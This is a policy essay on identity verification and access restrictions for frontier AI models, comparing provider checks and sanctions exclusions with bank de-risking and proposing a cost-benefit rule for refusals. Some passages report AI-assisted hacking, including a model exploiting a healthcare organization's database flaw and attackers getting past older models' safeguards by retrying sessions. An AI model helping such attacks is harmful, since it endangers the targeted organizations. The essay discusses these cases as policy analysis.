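Few people without ID are trying to buy access to an AI model. About 41% of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card, and a provider that requires a payment card will usually exclude them before it asks for a passport. API customers probably more often have a genuine document that a checking company cannot confirm. In mid-2022, around 635 million people lived in countries where nobody could verify an identity digitally, and around 375 million lived in countries that kept their identity records mainly on paper. A checking company can photograph a card from such a country, but it has no database to compare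 the card with.

Digital IDs can cause trouble too. OpenAI accepts only physical documents, so the roughly 16 million Indonesians who use their government's identity app can't use it for OpenAI's check. Most of them presumably also have the plastic card, but the rule will matter more if countries stop issuing cards.

Companies have a similar problem with business registers. OpenAI may check a business against registration or tax records, which is easy if the register is online and current. But suppose two programmers in Mogadishu run a real software firm with a paper certificate from a local office. They could send OpenAI a photo of the certificate, but whoever checks it would have to know what a genuine one looks like.

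A good register may not reveal much either. A Delaware company is easy to look up, but the state's public records don't name its owners, and in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to the federal government. A front company in Delaware may therefore pass a check that the Mogadishu firm fails, and in such cases the check measures how well a government keeps records.

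### Refugees, emigrants and people who cannot state their purpose

Refugees and emigrants often have papers from two countries, and a provider may treat the two differently. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which should help a Syrian engineer who lives in Berlin and has a Syrian passport and a German residence permit. But OpenAI also says an ID must come from "your country's government", without explaining whether that means the country of citizenship or of residence. Many refugees have no residence permit, and only about half of the world's countries clearly let foreigners register in their main ID system.

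Russians abroad have asked OpenAI whether a Russian passport rules someone out wherever they live. OpenAI did not reply when a poster raised the question in *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on its developer forum. Another poster found that Persona, the company that runs OpenAI's ID checks, has a category for Russian internal passports, so it can apparently recognize the document. Nobody in the thread reported trying to use one, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would accept it.

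A programmer who left Russia because they opposed the war therefore has no rule to check before handing over their passport. If they use Claude, they also have some reason to hesitate, because other users told the news site Meduza that they lost their accounts after showing a Russian passport.

Explaining their purpose can put some legitimate users at risk. A journalist might want a model to search thousands of leaked documents about a minister's bank accounts. Stating this honestly on an access form would create a record that names the journalist and the investigation. Even if the journalist trusts the provider, they may worry that someone could obtain the record through hacking or a court order. They could write "document analysis" instead, which is true and reveals nothing about the investigation, but a reviewer of sensitive work would reasonably want more detail. The people with the best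 reasons to be vague may therefore look much like the people the provider is trying to catch.

### What users say about failed checks

The direct evidence about failed checks comes from a handful of posts on OpenAI's forum. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Yasser Alenezi, a bug bounty hunter working with a Saudi program, described trying about ten times to join OpenAI's program for vetted security users with a national ID and a passport. Alenezi wondered whether the program was limited to certain regions, although Saudi Arabia is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. Another poster succeeded on an Apple device after trouble on Windows and Android, which suggests that faulty software could explain at least some of these failures.

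In the same thread, a user in South Korea reported more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national ID card, after which OpenAI's system refused to start another check. The user obtained a passport with a chip, which might well have worked, but had no way to submit it. Support would not override the result or explain it. An automated system may flag a hundred failures as someone testing forgeries, in which case retrying after bad photos caused the lockout.

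Chenchaohsun, a solo developer in Taiwan, immediately got an "Identity Mismatch" when OpenAI checked their identity. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, the developer guessed that the cause was having a national ID in Chinese and an OpenAI account in English, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The developer changed the account to match the English name on a passport, but a staff member said that OpenAI did not support retries and that support could not reset the check. The developer could keep using the older models.

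Chenchaohsun then planned to open a new account. OpenAI may block people who attempt several verifications, and a strict rule against retries can push honest customers to open new accounts, as fraudsters do.

These anecdotes don't show how often checks fail or whether the people who failed had genuine documents. South Korea and Taiwan are also wealthy and have well-developed ID systems. The posts show that trouble is not confined to countries with poor records, but they can't be used to estimate how a customer in Niger would fare.

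No provider, including OpenAI and Anthropic, appears to publish refusal rates by country. A useful table would show how many people from each country started a check, how many passed on the first attempt, and how many passed later with another document. OpenAI presumably has most of these numbers already. If 3% of Canadians and 40% of Nigerians failed at first, and most of those Nigerians later passed with a passport, OpenAI would have good evidence that its software reads Nigerian ID cards badly.

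### Where the check is not offered

Some security workers can't attempt Daybreak's check. OpenAI says the program "isn't available in every region" and that, under its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements, it cannot approve accounts where the program is unavailable. Its help article does not list those regions. People there can still use ChatGPT, but they cannot get reduced refusals as individuals, however good their security work is.

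Where Daybreak is available, individuals must pay for a plan and the required security key. This expense is small for an engineer in London but larger for a student in Dhaka, who may have to import the key, so the requirements filter applicants partly by income.

Ordinary access is much wider than access to Daybreak. In June 2026, OpenAI's list of supported countries for its API included Somalia, Afghanistan, Yemen and South Sudan, so OpenAI does not refuse a whole country just because its records are poor. The list left out China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* leaves out Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both of which OpenAI serves. A programmer in Kinshasa can therefore buy access to OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, with the same papers and purpose.

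Syria is a good test of how quickly companies reopen access after the law changes. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, US sanctions kept Syrians from many American services for years, sometimes because the law required it and sometimes because companies feared penalties. In May 2025, the US Treasury allowed technology companies to serve Syrians. The government ended its comprehensive sanctions in June, eased export controls in September and repealed another sanctions law in December (Cleary Trade Watch, *U.S. Government Removes Syria from List of State Sponsors of Terrorism*, 2026).

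OpenAI's list still did not include Syria the following June. OpenAI had some reason to wait, because the United States kept Syria on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until August 24, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026). Developers asked about the omission in two threads, *OpenAI availability in Syria* and *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*. The second thread pointed out that several other technology companies had already opened their services. OpenAI gave no official answer in either thread.

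The digital rights group Access Now warned that companies stay wary after legal restrictions are lifted. Their caution is understandable, because a company may be fined if its lawyer approves access too early, but loses only a few customers in a poor country if the lawyer waits another year. That delay may keep a programmer in Damascus from taking on foreign clients.

Sanctions on Iran are still in force, and researchers there lose access to more than chatbots. Opinio Juris' *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026) describes how the design-software company Autodesk blocks Iranian addresses, which shuts students out of standard engineering tools, and calls this over-compliance with sanctions. People can often get around such blocks with a VPN, and a well-funded state hacking group would have little trouble doing so, but the Internet Society notes that the burden falls hardest on women, ethnic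 minorities and rural people.

### Security teams outside the richest countries

Refusing an honest security team also harms the hospitals and banks it protects, because they stay easier to attack. No study seems to have measured this harm for Africa, South or Central Asia, or the Middle East. The limited evidence comes mostly from the lists of who got access.

In June 2026, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in 15 countries. It did not name the countries, but The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* repeats a list from the Financial Times. The list includes India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and several western European countries, but no country in Africa, Central Asia or the Middle East.

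This need not mean that Anthropic doubted anyone's papers. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to allocate a few places, and it favors global banks and makers of widely used software. Kyrgyzstan has only about 7 million people, so an attack that took down its entire power grid would fall far short of 100 million, although it would be a catastrophe for everyone who lived there.

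Countries such as Kyrgyzstan may benefit indirectly, since their users also get the fix when a partner repairs a flaw in common software. They benefit less if the flaw is in a system that a local contractor wrote for the tax office.

Some African researchers object to how decisions about access are made. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026), published two days after the US government withdrew its order against Anthropic's models, calls for an end to "arbitrary, unilateral restrictions" on advanced AI. It addresses who should decide and doesn't estimate how many people lost access. The June shutdown is a good example of what it opposes, because users in Nairobi lost access over a letter from Washington, with no say in the decision and no way to appeal.

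Anthropic has since found a way to help defenders without learning much more about them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can now have Mythos scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers never prompt the model directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack, and their identity therefore matters less. A dishonest customer could still learn about a flaw in code they had copied, but would get less help exploiting it.

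The scans require an enterprise plan, though, so a volunteer who maintains a hospital's software in Malawi would probably need a larger organization to run them. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, which might help some of these people by making the code they use more secure.

### What people use when they cannot get in

Many researchers who can't buy access to a model from its provider buy it from a reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these unofficial resellers, or shadow APIs, in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Among papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API, and 21 of these used a shadow API. They then searched other projects for the same web addresses and found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places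 where providers restrict access, such as China.

Some of these researchers were probably looking for a lower price, and the study does not separate them from those whom a provider had refused. But either group could produce bad science. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical test questions correctly through the official API, while what was supposedly the same model scored about 37% through the three shadow services that Zhang and colleagues tested. A doctor in Tehran who evaluated "Gemini" through such a service might warn colleagues against it after testing a different model.

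The sellers are also harder to identify than their customers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the study appeared. Someone whom OpenAI refuses because their ID is unreadable may end up sending confidential data to a seller they cannot identify.

Other people switch to models that anyone can download or use for free. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) finds that the Chinese model DeepSeek was most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Euronews (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share as 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. OpenAI supports none of these five countries, which probably explains much of DeepSeek's popularity there.

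Exclusion from OpenAI's list can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also did well in Ethiopia, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Niger, which are all on it. In those countries, DeepSeek benefited from offering its chatbot for free and promoting it through firms such as Huawei. People who can't easily pay an American company in dollars may not care whether it accepts customers from their country.

Exclusion has not stopped people from taking up AI. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using it rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). These estimates are rough because they rest on data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for each country. They also don't distinguish a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe from a researcher who needs the best model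 available. Losing access to OpenAI may be a small nuisance for the student, but the researcher has no free substitute for a frontier model until a free model catches up.

### What an ID check costs in privacy

Even people who would pass an ID check may have good reasons to refuse it. A leaked passport scan stays useful to fraudsters for years, and customers can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password. They also have to trust the provider and the company that does the checking.

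In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed the ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside company that handled customer support. Many of these users had sent their documents to appeal a decision about their age. An appeals process that collects more documents to correct mistakes therefore gives hackers more to steal, unless the company deletes the documents soon after deciding each appeal.

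There is less public evidence about Persona itself. The Blaze's *Gamers REVOLT over age-verify scheme subjecting users to 'suspicious entity detection'* repeats an allegation that a system OpenAI piloted was sending chatbot users' selfies to government agencies. It also says Discord backed away from a British trial of Persona after users protested. The Blaze is a partisan outlet and the allegation is unproven, so the article is weak evidence that Persona does this.

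Such a story would still understandably frighten an activist, who can't inspect Persona's systems and could go to prison for wrongly trusting them. If the activist decides not to apply, OpenAI will have no failed check to count. A provider could reduce the worry by publishing how long it and its checking company keep each image and how often governments request them.

Whether an identity check is reasonable also depends on what the customer gets in return. Even a cautious person may think it fair to show a passport for access to a model that can break into company networks. It is less reasonable to require one for a better image generator, which is one of the things OpenAI has put behind its check.

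### How banks dropped customers who cost too much to check

Banks faced this problem earlier, and researchers have measured it much better in banking. After 2001, governments demanded that banks do more to keep out terrorists and money launderers. Many banks responded by closing the accounts of whole categories of customers, such as charities that worked in war zones and small firms that sent migrants' money home. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards on money laundering, calls this practice of avoiding risk instead of managing it "de-risking".

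Suppose a small remittance firm pays a bank $20,000 a year in fees, and properly monitoring its transfers takes half of one employee's time, which costs $40,000 a year. The bank loses money on the firm even if every transfer is legitimate. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop such customers.

A bank in a small country needs a correspondent bank, a larger bank abroad that handles its foreign payments. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of the payments rose. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. A careful bank should do this if those countries are riskier, but it also made foreign payments harder for honest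 importers there because of the failings of the local police.

### Somalia's remittances

This affected ordinary people in Somalia. Somalis abroad were sending home about $1.3 billion a year, more than the country received in aid or investment, according to *Hanging by a Thread* (2015), a report by Oxfam and two other organizations. Families used the money for food, school fees and medicine. Somalia had no working national ID system and hardly any banks, so a bank in California or London could not easily confirm who collected the money.

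In 2013, the British bank Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest Somali remittance company, that it would close the company's account. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order on competition grounds, and the two sides later settled, agreeing on a period for the company to move elsewhere. In the United States, most Somali transfers went through a single small bank, Merchants Bank of California. In 2014, a regulator ordered Merchants to improve its controls, and in February 2015 the bank closed the accounts of the Somali remittance firms.

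Money transfer firms kept sending money after losing bank accounts. *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, draws on interviews with 12 firms that sent money to Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal. All 12 had lost bank accounts in the previous decade, and nine had started using channels outside the banking system, such as cash couriers. Couriers carried some of the cash for Somalia across borders.

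Nobody knows whether less money reached terrorists, and a direct measure was never likely because criminals do not report their income. The auditors found that the Treasury also lacked the data to tell how far remittances had shifted out of the banks. But investigators can trace bank transfers far more easily than cash, so moving honest families' money into cash probably made suspicious payments harder to spot. Researchers and activists who turn to shadow APIs create much the same problem for a model provider.

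### Why refusing was the safe choice

The banks had good reason to be cautious, since admitting the wrong customer could be very expensive. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 after Mexican drug money passed through its accounts and it processed payments that broke US sanctions. BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for sanctions violations, and TD Bank paid about $3 billion in 2024 over money laundering. Banks usually paid nothing when they wrongly closed a Somali family's only channel for money.

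Banks could refuse nearly all businesses, and most individuals outside the EU, with almost no legal risk. Dahabshiil was an exception, because it won a court order that delayed Barclays from closing its account. Since 2014, EU law has also given people who live legally in the EU, including asylum seekers, the right to a basic payment account, and a bank needs a legal ground to refuse them.

As early as 2014, the FATF objected to de-risking, saying that its standards did not require banks to cut off whole classes of customers and that banks should judge customers case by case. This changed little, because a bank could still be fined if it misjudged a customer.

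In February 2025, the Financial Action Task Force amended its standards. Under Recommendation 1, measures should now be "proportionate" to the risk, and countries must allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. Supervisors should also consider what a bank has already done to reduce a risk, so that they don't push it into excessive caution. Remote customers no longer count as potentially high-risk if the bank has suitable safeguards for checking them. Guidance published that June gave examples of how to serve people with few documents. It is too early to tell whether banks have reopened many accounts as a result. The changes should help most where a national supervisor tells banks plainly that it will accept simpler checks.

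Unlike banks, AI companies need not spend more on checking an ordinary customer than that customer brings in, because automated ID checks are cheap. Cases that the software can't settle are expensive. If a reviewer spends half an hour on the Mogadishu firm's certificate and the firm spends $15 a month on the API, the provider may lose money on it for months. A rule that nobody can override a failed check avoids this expense, though OpenAI has not given cost as its reason for having one.

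AI providers also face legal incentives like those of the banks. The June order against Anthropic came with a threat of prosecution for serving foreigners, but no official seems to have threatened a provider for refusing an honest Syrian programmer. Providers want paying customers, which is probably why ordinary accounts remain open in many countries with poor records. But they gain less from admitting one more bug hunter to a restricted program, and they could lose a great deal if that person turns out to be a criminal.

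## Comparing the two defaults

In each of the cases below, a company, bank or government had to decide about customers without knowing something important about them.

| Case | Unconfirmed fact | What the refusal covered | Who decided | Appeal | Misuse stopped | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organization verification | Identity, or whether a company exists | Some models and features | OpenAI | Sometimes, but staff can't override a result | Unknown | Customers with no accepted ID, or unwilling to show it |
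| OpenAI's Daybreak | Purpose and trustworthiness | Reduced refusals and the Cyber models | OpenAI, later reportedly with the US government | Users can reapply | Not published | Freelancers and people in regions without the program |
| June 2026 US order | Nationality | Two models, for everybody | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | None, though one customer sued | None known | Every Fable and Mythos user |
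| US lists of approved customers | Criteria not published | Early access to the strongest models | US officials | None published | Unknown | Companies left off the lists |
| Anthropic's open sign-up with later bans | Purpose | Nothing at first, then the whole account | Anthropic | Yes | Several known operations, often after some harm | Victims of early misuse, and customers banned by mistake |
| Country and ownership rules | Whether a customer would help a hostile state or a rival | Every model | Anthropic and OpenAI | Against a ban, but a good purpose doesn't qualify anyone | Little of the large-scale distillation | Ordinary users and firms in those countries |
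| US Unverified List | Whether a buyer is genuine, or where goods went | License exceptions | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Yes, with other proof if a visit is impossible | Not measured | Listed buyers and their suppliers |
| Bank de-risking | Who received money, and why | Whole accounts | Banks | Rarely | Unknown | Migrants' families and charities |

Under either default, the harm from an AI company's mistakes falls mostly on others. If OpenAI's check wrongly rejects a freelancer, OpenAI loses a subscription, but the freelancer may lose a client. Under open sign-up, the organizations harmed are those an attacker breaks into before the company bans the attacker.

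Open sign-up has produced much more evidence of stopped misuse than refusal by default has. This doesn't show that bans work better than refusals, because a provider has no logs from people it refused.

The cases differ most in how much the customer lost. A programmer wrongly refused by organization verification may lose access to one model, while one wrongly refused under a country rule loses access to all of the company's models. How accurate a check is therefore matters less when the refusal is narrow, and a provider that can't improve its check can still do less damage by refusing access to fewer models.

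### A rule for one unconfirmed customer

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to give one unconfirmed customer access to a model. Five quantities matter:

- p is the share of unconfirmed customers who intend harm.
- H is the harm, in dollars, that one such customer could do with the model if nothing got in the way.
- m is the share of that harm that the provider's safeguards miss.
- e is the share of harmful customers who would get equivalent access somewhere else.
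- B is the loss to one legitimate customer whom the provider refuses, after they have switched to the next best option.

A refusal prevents harm only if the customer meant harm, the safeguards would have missed it, and the customer can't get the same help elsewhere. On average it prevents p × m × (1 − e) × H. It costs a legitimate customer B, and the customer is legitimate with probability 1 − p. Refusal therefore pays when

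p × m × (1 − e) × H > (1 − p) × B

The inputs in the two examples that follow are invented, and B is $5,000 in both.

The first case is a public model with good safeguards. One customer in 1,000 intends harm (p = 0.001), the safeguards miss a fifth of it (m = 0.2), and half of the attackers could use an equivalent alternative (e = 0.5). On average, refusing a customer then prevents one ten-thousandth of H and costs $4,995, so refusal is worthwhile only if H exceeds about $50 million. Few criminals could do that much damage with the help of a well-guarded model, so the provider should grant access.

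The second request is for reduced refusals on a model that can break into company networks. People who want to attack networks are more likely to ask for this, so p is 0.01. The safeguards miss most of the harm in this case (m = 0.8), and only a fifth of attackers have an equivalent model (e = 0.2). Refusing is better if H exceeds about $0.77 million, and a ransomware gang could do that much damage to a single hospital.

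The next table starts from the first example and changes one input at a time.

| Change to the first example | Refusal pays if H exceeds about |
|---|---|
| No change | $50 million |
| p rises from 0.001 to 0.01 | $5 million |
| m rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | $12.5 million |
| e falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | $31 million |
| e rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | $250 million |
| B falls from $5,000 to $500 | $5 million |

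The threshold in the second example is about 65 times lower than in the first. The change in p accounts for a factor of ten, the change in m for a factor of four, and the change in e for only 1.6. The large effect of p is awkward because providers know less about p than about anything else in the formula.

The formula also treats its inputs as independent, but they probably aren't. Skilled attackers can do more harm than clumsy ones and are better at getting past safeguards, which makes refusing them more valuable. But they are also better at finding another model, which makes refusing them less valuable.

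### What the rule leaves out

H is an average, which can be misleading when a few outcomes are enormous. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 people who misuse a biology model would each do $10,000 of damage, and the remaining one would start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The average is about $100 million, nearly all of it from one person. A provider's first thousand cases of misuse would probably not include that person. The provider would then estimate H at $10,000, apply the rule and grant everyone access.

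But the rule could justify refusing even harmless requests, such as translating a menu, if H can be based on any imagined disaster. Before refusing, a provider should have some evidence that the model brings people meaningfully closer to causing the disaster, such as a test in which novices get further with it than without it. With that evidence, the provider might reasonably refuse even below the threshold, because nobody can compensate the victims of an epidemic afterwards.

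The rule is also unfair to people with little money. A week without a security model might cost a London bank $50,000 and the only programmer at a Malawian clinic $200. Using those figures for B makes refusing the programmer 250 times easier to justify, even though the clinic may be hurt more than the bank. If the provider estimates p by country, other people's conduct also counts against the programmer, who may already have lost a bank account for much the same reason.

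Finally, nobody has a good estimate of p. Providers' ban counts don't give one because they include teenagers and people in unsupported countries as well as criminals. Anthropic studied accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that the share of medium- or high-risk actors rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. This is useful evidence that H is rising, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary customers mean harm.

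The value of p also depends on how the provider's policy compares with those of other companies. If every other company starts asking for passports, the one that doesn't will attract the people the others turned away, and its old estimate of p will be too low.

A provider that is unsure of p can try a range of values. In the first example, if p could be anything from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the threshold runs from about $500 million down to $5 million. If the model could help one person do $20,000 of damage, H is far below that range, and the provider can admit the customer without knowing p more precisely. If H falls inside the range, the choice between full access and refusal depends on a guess about p, and a compromise that works for either value will usually be better.

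### Whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere

The evidence about e is better, at least for hacking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on November 24. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anybody can download and run open models, also called open-weight models.

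Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organization's systems handled database queries. Loui said hackers were getting good results from older models, whose safeguards they can easily overcome by starting a new session and trying again.

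For ordinary attacks like this, e is probably high. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as finding that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. Refusing such an attacker access to Fable would have changed little. However, the NCSC didn't estimate what share of attackers used open models, so its finding doesn't provide a number for the formula.

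OpenAI can do nothing about an open model that someone has already downloaded. But a reseller may be getting its access from OpenAI through false accounts or stolen keys, which OpenAI can try to shut off. Part of e therefore measures how well providers enforce their own rules.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, it got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months before it. AISI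 thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them.

Others have found similar gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

The gap has lasted, but open models are now highly capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for approved partners since June, and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The restriction on Mythos 5 therefore gave defenders a lead of about five months over the general public, and keeping it now would protect far fewer people.

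The best reply is that the gap matters most for the strongest capabilities, because a single attacker can do the most harm with them. AISI adds that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed its hardest network, presumably the one that both Astra models broke into. In a joint British and American test in July, an earlier Kimi model was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits and could not reach the hardest levels, The Decoder reported. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

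This reply is sound for GPT-6.2 Astra, where e may be close to zero for a few more months, but it doesn't justify a permanent rule.

Open models help honest customers too. If a refused engineer can download a model nearly as good, B falls along with the value of refusing an attacker. Suppose half of all attackers can switch to an open model, and open models also halve an honest customer's loss. The two changes cancel, and the threshold for H stays the same. Substitutes weaken the case for refusal only if attackers can use them more easily than honest customers can.

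Criminals who are refused access can often get a model elsewhere, because they are willing to buy from an illegal reseller or run an unfamiliar Chinese model on a rented server. A bank's lawyers would forbid using the reseller and might spend months reviewing the Chinese model.

### Who favors which policy

Graded access by capability has the most detailed defenses. OpenAI and Anthropic both practice it, and Wybitul proposed a version for questions about pathogens. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would go further, sorting every AI system into one of three tiers. Anyone could use the weakest systems, even anonymously. The middle tier would require registration and, for its stronger systems, an identity check. Systems at or near the frontier would be open only to vetted organizations with a legitimate need, and the provider would log everything they did.

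The paper assigns a system's tier by its capability, its autonomy, the domain it works in, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest tier on any of these applies, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the bottom tier by calling it a teaching aid. This is a sensible defense against false statements by developers. It does less about false statements by customers, and the paper doesn't explain how anyone would confirm a customer's legitimate need.

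The plan is also much stricter than what the companies do now. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra are frontier models, so a programmer who uses them today would lose both unless a vetted organization provided access. OpenAI currently withholds only Astra's help with attacks.

The two approaches also differ mathematically. Toh and Jain set a maximum tolerable risk and allow as much access as possible without exceeding it. Their formula has no term for what refused customers lose, so the result would be the same whether a refusal prevented someone from writing a few poems or developing a cancer drug. They acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They also accept that their plan depends on evaluation methods that are still new and on institutions that can cooperate across borders, and that some developers will publish their models' weights regardless.

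Broad access with monitoring has more practitioners than advocates. Google and Anthropic follow it for most customers, and the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan recommended watching for abnormal behavior after access. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, goes further and supports publishing models that nobody can monitor. He argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face is a good example, since it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in.

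Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Hospital IT staff may need a month to install a patch, even if a model wrote it in a minute. Papadatos's point also applies to monitored access, because monitoring usually catches a new kind of attack only after somebody has tried it. Delangue is more persuasive about capabilities that attackers already have, where withholding a model mostly hurts defenders.

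The Trump administration is the clearest example of the third position, government approval. Its June executive order provided for "trusted partners" who get new models early. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), accepts the idea but objects that the order has no public criteria for choosing the partners. Liu wants a federal standards agency to publish criteria based on what an organization does, so that a company that runs a power grid, for example, could see whether it qualified. Liu also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models the system covers and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

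Secrecy about the rules has troubled people on both the left and the right. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. The White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework governs models rather than customers, but a small company is in much the same position if it doesn't know the rules for customer access.

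Published criteria would make government approval fairer, but they would probably favor organizations the government already knows, such as American utilities. Graded access fits the decision rule best because H, m and e all vary by capability. But the rule doesn't determine whether a company or a government should set the grades.

### Designs between access and refusal

A provider can usually do something in between, and most such designs work by changing one or two inputs to the rule.

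The simplest option is to give unconfirmed customers access with standard safeguards. These customers keep most of the model's value, so B is small, and the filters reduce m. This works well for someone who wants code reviewed or a spreadsheet explained. It fails for people whose legitimate work looks most like misuse, such as penetration testers (people whom companies pay to attack their systems). It also fails when an attacker splits a project into innocent-looking pieces.

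Spending limits reduce H by limiting how much work the model does. They are a good defense against distillation, which needs an enormous number of answers, although a laboratory can get around them with thousands of accounts. They work poorly against hacking because it has become cheap. AISI calculated that a long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A limit of $100 a month would have allowed any one of these attempts, but a bank scanning all its code would reach that limit on the first morning.

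Under delayed access, approved defenders get a new model first and everyone else gets it some months later. AISI treats the time by which open models lag as preparation time, and a delay of four to seven months would end around when refusal stops achieving much. But defenders have to use that time. If an approved company fixes a flaw in January and a clinic installs the fix in August, the clinic is exposed for seven months and may not have had the model to find the flaw itself. Rushed patching also has risks. Johnson mentions recent American outages that appear to come partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found.

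A fixed delay also relies on a guess about how quickly other companies will catch up. It would be better to end the delay when tests show that a freely available model can do the same thing, even if that happens after two months.

With institutional vouching, a university, employer or national cybersecurity team confirms an applicant's identity and line of work. This should lower p, because most criminals can't find a respectable institution to vouch for them. But an institution that loses nothing when it is wrong has little reason to be careful, and some would sell their endorsements. A provider could stop accepting endorsements from institutions whose applicants misbehave, but institutions would then vouch only for people they knew well, which would again exclude the self-taught student. Vouching also fails if the institution shares the bad purpose, as the Malian intelligence service would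 have.

A provider could accept alternative documents from people whose usual papers are missing or unreadable, such as a tax receipt, a bank statement, a signed contract or a public record of reported software flaws. BIS does something similar when a government blocks its visit. But each extra kind of document gives forgers another option, and the provider learns little more about purpose from any of them.

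A provider can require logging, with no zero data retention option, for customers whose purpose it can't confirm. It can then connect a series of odd requests and stop an attack partway, which reduces m. Logs don't help if the harm takes only one afternoon or if nobody reads them. Logging is also a problem for honest people with secrets. A journalist who can't explain an investigation on a form won't want a company to store every question about it for 30 days.

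Human reviewers can handle cases that confuse software, such as a name with two spellings. However, they are slow and expensive, and a persuasive liar may fool them more easily than software. They may also favor applicants who write good English and work for familiar companies. A provider could check whether the company's name affects decisions by giving two reviewers the same file with the name removed from one copy.

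Appeals reduce B only if someone answers them, because they work by shortening mistaken refusals. A deadline helps, but the provider has to decide what happens if it misses one. Letting the refusal stand makes the deadline meaningless, while granting full access means attackers will overwhelm the reviewers with appeals. A reasonable compromise is to keep the applicant under standard safeguards throughout and send a late appeal to a senior reviewer, with a reason the applicant can read.

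### One applicant

Suppose a security researcher runs a two-person company in a country with no public company register. They have a passport, a paper certificate for the company, and a contract to test a local bank's payment system. They want GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse fewer of their requests during the job.

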